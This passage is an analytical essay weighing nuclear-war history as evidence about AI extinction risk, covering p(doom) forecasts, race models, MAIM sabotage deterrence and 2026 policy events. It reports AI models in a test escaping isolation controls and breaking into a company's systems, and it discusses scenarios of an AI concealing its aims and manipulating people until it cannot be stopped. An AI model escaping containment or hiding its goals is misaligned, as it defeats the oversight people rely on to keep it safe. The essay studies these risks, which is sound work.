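Even so, people can learn from the fact that they are still alive, as Thomas argued about nuclear war. The evidence comes from the years they have survived, so a hundred failed forecasts that humanity would be extinct by 2000 amount to a single observation, that humanity survived to 2000. Nor does the problem excuse Snow's forecast, because several nuclear explosions in the 1960s would have left plenty of people alive to see that he was right.

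The same goes for the parts of an AI forecast that stop short of extinction. Pinker points out that *AI 2027* called 2027 the most likely year when it was published, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote. If the developments it predicted by 2027 don't occur, it should lose some credibility. But the killing in the passage he quotes happens in 2030, so a peaceful 2027 wouldn't refute that prediction.

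### If survival was luck

On the luck reading, the decades without nuclear war should not reassure us about AI. Some people are reassured because governments that often behaved badly still managed to live with thousands of nuclear weapons, and so might manage AI too.

Several writers on AI risk read nuclear history this way. In the introduction to *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord tells the famous version of the B-59 submarine story, which is weaker evidence than his readers might suppose. Mandel, who considers AI a pressing existential risk, mentions several close calls that raise the question of how long people can avoid a nuclear catastrophe. Max Tegmark, who thought there might have been a nuclear war without Petrov and Arkhipov, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

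None of this makes extinction by AI more likely. If the person in the worked example decides that the near misses cancel out the quiet years, he should drop his discount and return to 5.5 percent. To go higher, he would have to treat the near misses as strong evidence that the nuclear warnings were right, and assume that the AI warnings are therefore right too. This repeats the earlier doubtful inference from nuclear warnings to AI warnings, in the other direction.

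Near misses with AI would be much better evidence about extinction by AI than near misses with torpedoes. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that such incidents helped persuade Coxon to speak out. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, says that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents and that better security practices may be a more attainable first step, though he declines to predict the future.

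As with the nuclear false alarms, it helps to ask how many barriers were left. A great many must have stood between a break-in at a start-up and the death of everyone on Earth, so the incident was nowhere near extinction. But engineers had built the barrier that failed specifically to contain the models, and its failure should count for more in a forecast about AI than anything that happened off Cuba.

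### If Anders described a condition

If we don't read Anders's diagnosis as a forecast, decades without nuclear war can't show whether similar warnings about AI are reliable, so we have to judge those warnings on evidence about AI.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he was very worried. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation is right, but it assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 percent, which is part of what he wants to find out.

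People who publish a p(doom), however, can't use Anders's defence. The bombs he wrote about already existed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Hubinger has made a forecast, with a probability and a deadline.

This forecast is also hard to test by waiting. If people are still alive in 2036, Hubinger can correctly say that this was always the more likely outcome. Someone who began by thinking a 10 percent risk and a 1 percent risk equally likely would by then be only 52 percent confident of the lower one. If Hubinger's fear comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that people can judge how plausible the futures in these papers are, but can't prove or disprove them. They found many of the papers' claims bold and poorly supported.

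Harford describes one way around this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring experts' predictions, is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people. People will be around to see whether those happen, and a forecaster who does well on them deserves a bit more trust about the larger ones. The project puts the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. But a billion deaths is far more than a thousand, and skill at forecasting accidents might not carry over to forecasting a deliberate takeover.

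The other way is to examine the steps that extinction would require. Kraus (2025) takes this approach in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Richards and colleagues go further and look for checkpoints, which are developments that would have to come before extinction and that people could notice. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines also ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. People would see that change coming over many years. Governments could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

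This is the right kind of argument because evidence about robots and factories is relevant to it. Its weakness is that people might pass a checkpoint without recognising it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, and in the meantime it cures diseases and ends poverty. People would welcome the new factories. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs, but they mainly recommend teaching people to resist manipulation, as companies now train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That seems optimistic against a system much cleverer than its users. Their case therefore depends on whether researchers can tell what an AI is trying to do, and nuclear history provides no evidence about that.

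### Whether doubters of AI risk are blind

Anders's diagnosis is tempting to people who fear AI and can't understand why others don't. Yudkowsky and Soares make a very similar diagnosis in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of their book's online supplement. They suspect that many founders of AI companies understood the arguments in the abstract but never felt them. In their account, these founders saw the end of the world as an exciting story, "too huge to properly grasp", and didn't picture their friends dead or feel what people would normally feel about killing two billion children.

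The two authors compare AI with bridges. Engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below one in 100,000 over fifty years, whereas Amodei smiles as he explains that his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. This recalls the Army office that accepted a one in 125 risk of an accidental atomic explosion.

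But the supplement also gives several explanations that don't require blindness, including money, status, optimism and habit. For more than two decades, anaesthetists tolerated a death rate about a hundred times higher than necessary because it looked low compared with the rest of surgery. They brought it down in the 1980s with simple monitoring standards. They had presumably always been able to imagine a patient dying, so a lack of imagination probably doesn't explain the delay.

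The charge of apocalypse blindness is also aimed at people who *accept* that the risk is high. Someone who says that AI has a one in five chance of ending the world, and then goes back to building it, should explain why. He may believe that others would build it less carefully, but it is reasonable to ask whether he has grasped what his own estimate means. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and stays calm is behaving as we would expect from his estimate. The only way to show that he should be less calm is to give evidence about AI that his estimate is too low.

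Ethics Unwrapped agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that incentives, optimism and the difficulty of imagining something that doesn't exist are driving people recklessly towards superintelligence. But it declines to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because the experts disagree. Psychology can help explain why people missed a danger, but only after someone has shown that the danger exists.

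The doubters in turn charge that the alarmed are only marketing their products. Alexander replies that academics with no company to promote are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. That is good evidence that he meant what he said and, by the test of conduct, that he had grasped it well enough to act, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

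People can understand the danger and still live ordinary, busy lives. According to BJGP Life's *if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares end their book with C. S. Lewis's 1948 advice about the atomic bomb: "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things". Anders, who looked for fear in the streets of Vienna, would have counted people who took that advice among the blind.

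## Whether the conditions of nuclear restraint hold for AI

If governments avoided nuclear war because they understood the danger, they might handle AI equally well. But conditions were unusually favorable. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and anyone who started a nuclear war could expect to suffer in it. Few states had nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the weapons, and nobody made money by using them. If these conditions don't hold for AI, nuclear restraint is much weaker evidence that people will restrain AI.

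*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found much more doubt. She thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it helps to know that a policy won't work.

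### Seeing the danger and sharing it

Several scholars in Hatz's review contrast the world's united response to Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI. No AI has destroyed a city, so people who fear extinction by AI have to imagine something nobody has seen. If Anders was right that people couldn't grasp even the bomb, whose effects they could see in photographs, they will probably find the dangers of AI even harder to grasp.

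But seeing Hiroshima didn't produce much restraint by itself. For a few years after the war, serious people considered giving an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Shared vulnerability therefore seems to have mattered more than the memory of Hiroshima.

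It might seem to matter even more for AI, because a company whose system killed everyone would kill its own staff too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this would not stop a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of thinking people can. In his model two rivals compete for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, while a disaster hurts both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 5 and deployment costs 1, and that whichever system comes first has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 100. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth:

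- Deploying first: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −6.5
- Letting the rival deploy: −0.1 × 100 = −10

Deploying is a bad bet, but it is better than coming second. The expected loss from the disaster is 10 either way, so it does not affect the comparison. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000, both results would be far worse, but deploying first would still be better by 3.5. With the original numbers, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above about 12, yet each side prefers to go first once the prize is above about 1.1. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

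In a nuclear stand-off, a government that doesn't attack makes catastrophe less likely, so a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back. Tan gets a different result for AI because he assumes that if one side doesn't deploy, the other will. If neither deployed, each would get a payoff of zero, which is better than −6.5. He acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that cooperation could be stable when a disaster would do more harm than winning would do good. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain both sides, but only if each believes that the other will stop too.

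Fear makes the race worse if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. Letting the rival deploy is then worth −20, and the advantage of going first rises from 3.5 to 13.5. If the disaster is valued at −1,000 instead of −100, the advantage is 103.5. Anders hoped that people who really felt the danger would stop, but for a developer in this position, that feeling would be a reason to hurry. This may be why some people publish a high p(doom) and go on building AI.

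### Counting chips

Nuclear inspectors can count warheads and track uranium and plutonium, which makes it easier for rivals to trust each other. Advanced AI is harder to track because it is software, which is easy to copy, and because private companies develop most of it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) puts the number of US laboratories developing frontier models at a dozen or more.

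Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Baker (2023), which Hatz reviews, argues that verification might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focused on hardware. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground.

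Inspectors would find AI chips harder to count than warheads, because chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect. Theft is also a bigger problem with AI. After Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough hardware to run it.

An inspector who finds a warhead knows roughly what it can do. AI developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their next model and can extend them considerably after training, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The amount of hardware used is also an unreliable guide to a model's abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors, and AI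 Frontiers reports that senior officials in Washington professed surprise.

### Profit

AI companies make their money by releasing models, whereas no company lost revenue when Truman and Eisenhower kept the bomb in reserve. Axios reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's upcoming share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. The nuclear taboo also depended on treating any use of the bomb as a violation. No such rule could cover AI as a whole, because most uses are harmless and many are popular. A prohibition would have to separate superintelligence from the useful products that lead up to it.

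Tan proposes changing the rewards. If the loser in the worked example received half the prize, deploying first would be worth −8.75 and letting the rival deploy −7.75, so neither side would want to go first. A regulator could also make developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. To remove the incentive entirely, the deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from global ruin. Tan admits that nobody could pay this, but thinks a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployment. Either scheme would need an authority that both Washington and Beijing obeyed, and none exists.

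### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of retaliation can't deter a state from building superintelligence the way it deters a nuclear attack. If the state loses control of its system, there may be nobody left to retaliate, and if it keeps control, it may be too powerful to punish. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang therefore proposed that states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

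The sabotage could escalate from covert operations and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Governments would discuss in advance what would provoke them, and the threat of sabotage would help them demand inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

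Critics doubt that governments could detect the dash to superintelligence they are supposed to prevent. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service, and American officials mistake this for such a dash. They could also miss a new model design that made the number of chips less important. In 1979 NORAD's officers checked a false warning against a separate radar system, but no instrument measures how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. A government that expected its rival to attack on such poor information would be tempted to attack first.

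MIRI adds that sabotage would probably only cause delay. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but not stopping them. The plan also looks circular, because governments need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but are supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack a rival who crosses it. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

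In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND make a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but predicts that it would slow AI down rather than halt it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain as a deterrent.

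Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. It might push a rival towards less dangerous methods, and the rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so other states would have time to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that the plan would work as nuclear deterrence does, partly because states could not rely on retaliation and could not always tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor knowing who attacked, since the sabotage itself stops the project.

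That is a good answer, but it shows how little MAIM resembles what kept the nuclear peace. A nuclear state can wait if it can still hit back after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long loses everything, which brings back the pressure to strike first that worried Waltz.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War. Resilience could help with the problem in Tan's model, because a country that could tolerate coming second would have less reason to race, but it would not help against an AI that killed everybody.

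### Whether a failure would leave time for repairs

People who survive a near miss by luck can still learn from it. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line after the Cuban missile crisis, and NORAD's officers had learned to distrust their computers by the third false alarm. People might learn from AI accidents in the same way. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI and argues that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Jackson thinks firms and countries that prepare for them will gain an advantage, which assumes that people survive the incidents and can repair the damage.

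AI may offer more chances than the bomb to learn from small failures. Companies use it for so many small tasks that it often fails in small ways, and engineers can study those failures, whereas nobody could safely learn about nuclear war this way. Hatz describes proposals to copy the incident reporting that has made nuclear power and aviation safer.

Others fear that an AI failure could happen too fast to repair. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a developer might lose control shortly after AI systems begin doing research at machine speed, and AI Frontiers cites a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which superintelligence emerges in "minutes, hours, or days". A false nuclear alarm stops being dangerous once everyone knows it is false, but discovering that an AI has escaped control does not make it safe.

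A disaster that frightened both sides could change what each expects of the other, as the Cuban missile crisis seems to have done. Tan therefore goes too far in expecting even "warning shots", disasters that people survive, to leave the race unchanged because the winner would still take the prize. But repairs after small failures will help prevent a large one only if it is similar. For example, dealing with a hundred break-ins may teach engineers very little about a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

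### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of whether fear of AI changes what people do. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests. A company loses something by giving up a planned release, so this is better evidence than a signed statement. But the tests affected OpenAI's schedule more than its direction, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

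The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September is weaker evidence. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and nobody yet knows whether the companies will keep them when they become expensive. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI, but Congress has not passed it.

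In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit Beijing to anything, but it is encouraging because the two sides in Tan's race are more likely to stop together if both fear the same disaster.

Meanwhile, Axios wrote in September that frontier AI had made "breathtaking leaps" within a year, including in its ability to accelerate AI research. The less that research depends on people, the closer it comes to the recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter.

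Someone who thinks restraint prevented nuclear war will recognize this mixture from nuclear history. Eisenhower also warned of the danger and then approved a more permissive nuclear policy, and the superpowers signed no treaty limiting their long-range forces until 1972. Governments may be learning about AI faster than they learned about the bomb. But deterrence was already restraining them while they learned about the bomb, and nothing comparable restrains AI developers while governments learn about AI.

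If the nuclear danger was overstated, the alarm about AI in 2026 resembles Washington's alarm in 1950 about another world war. OpenAI caught a faulty model by testing it, which didn't require anyone to picture the end of humanity. However, in Mueller's account the great powers kept the peace because they were content with what they had, whereas AI companies and their governments plainly want what they are racing for.

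Those who attribute the decades without nuclear war to luck would ask what the tests missed. By Pelopidas's definition, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as control, because a check worked as its designers intended. If a dangerous model passed the same tests but happened to do no harm, that would be luck, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

If Anders was describing a condition, none of these measures ends it, since people could still destroy themselves with nuclear weapons. He thought people could never unlearn how to make the bomb. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a ban could still keep people from learning how to build one, though it would have to last.

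### Scholars who apply Anders to AI

Elke Schwarz's article "Günther Anders in Silicon Valley", published in *Utopia Inverted* (2019), a special issue of *Thesis Eleven* on Anders, examines how people talk about AI. She uses Anders's concepts of the Promethean gap and Promethean shame, the inferiority people feel in front of their own products. She finds many exaggerated claims that AI will bring either an "incredible miracle" or an "incredible horror", and she wants to turn attention back to the responsibilities of those who make the technology. Like Anders, she concludes that people must exercise their moral imagination. That may not be enough in a race, because fear can make a developer hurry.

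In the Cambridge dissertation *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) applies Anders to the researchers who study human extinction. They tend to think their subject is new, but Hecker argues that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders worked on its deeper problems decades ago. *Calamity Theory* similarly complains that writers on existential risk never discuss what "existential" means or how the word relates to existential philosophy. These are reasonable criticisms of how the field sees itself, but they are not evidence about how likely extinction is.

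Hecker also compares a remark by Anders with one by Yudkowsky. Anders wrote that if the atom bomb could speak, it would say that it was all the same whether the world existed or not. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI would neither hate nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms" that it could use for something else. Hecker reads both remarks as expressing the fear of a view in which a person is only matter. He argues that existential risk researchers share that scientific view, and so are trying to save humanity by a logic that can't make sense of humanity. This seems wrong, because a doctor can regard a patient as a collection of cells and still want to keep her alive.

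Hecker is more persuasive in arguing that researchers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped a machine would bring people safely out of the time of the end, which Anders thought could finish only with humanity's end. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that superintelligence could virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids and natural pandemics and reduce the risk of accidents with other technologies. Yudkowsky, in the 2008 essay, called smarter-than-human intelligence the way out of humanity's most dangerous phase.

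Yudkowsky now wants nobody to build superintelligence by anything like current methods, but the hope he described makes restraint harder for anyone who still shares it. A government that forbids superintelligence must give up whatever protection it might have brought, as well as any military advantage. A president who decided against using the hydrogen bomb gave up a military advantage at most, because nobody expected the bomb to prevent pandemics.
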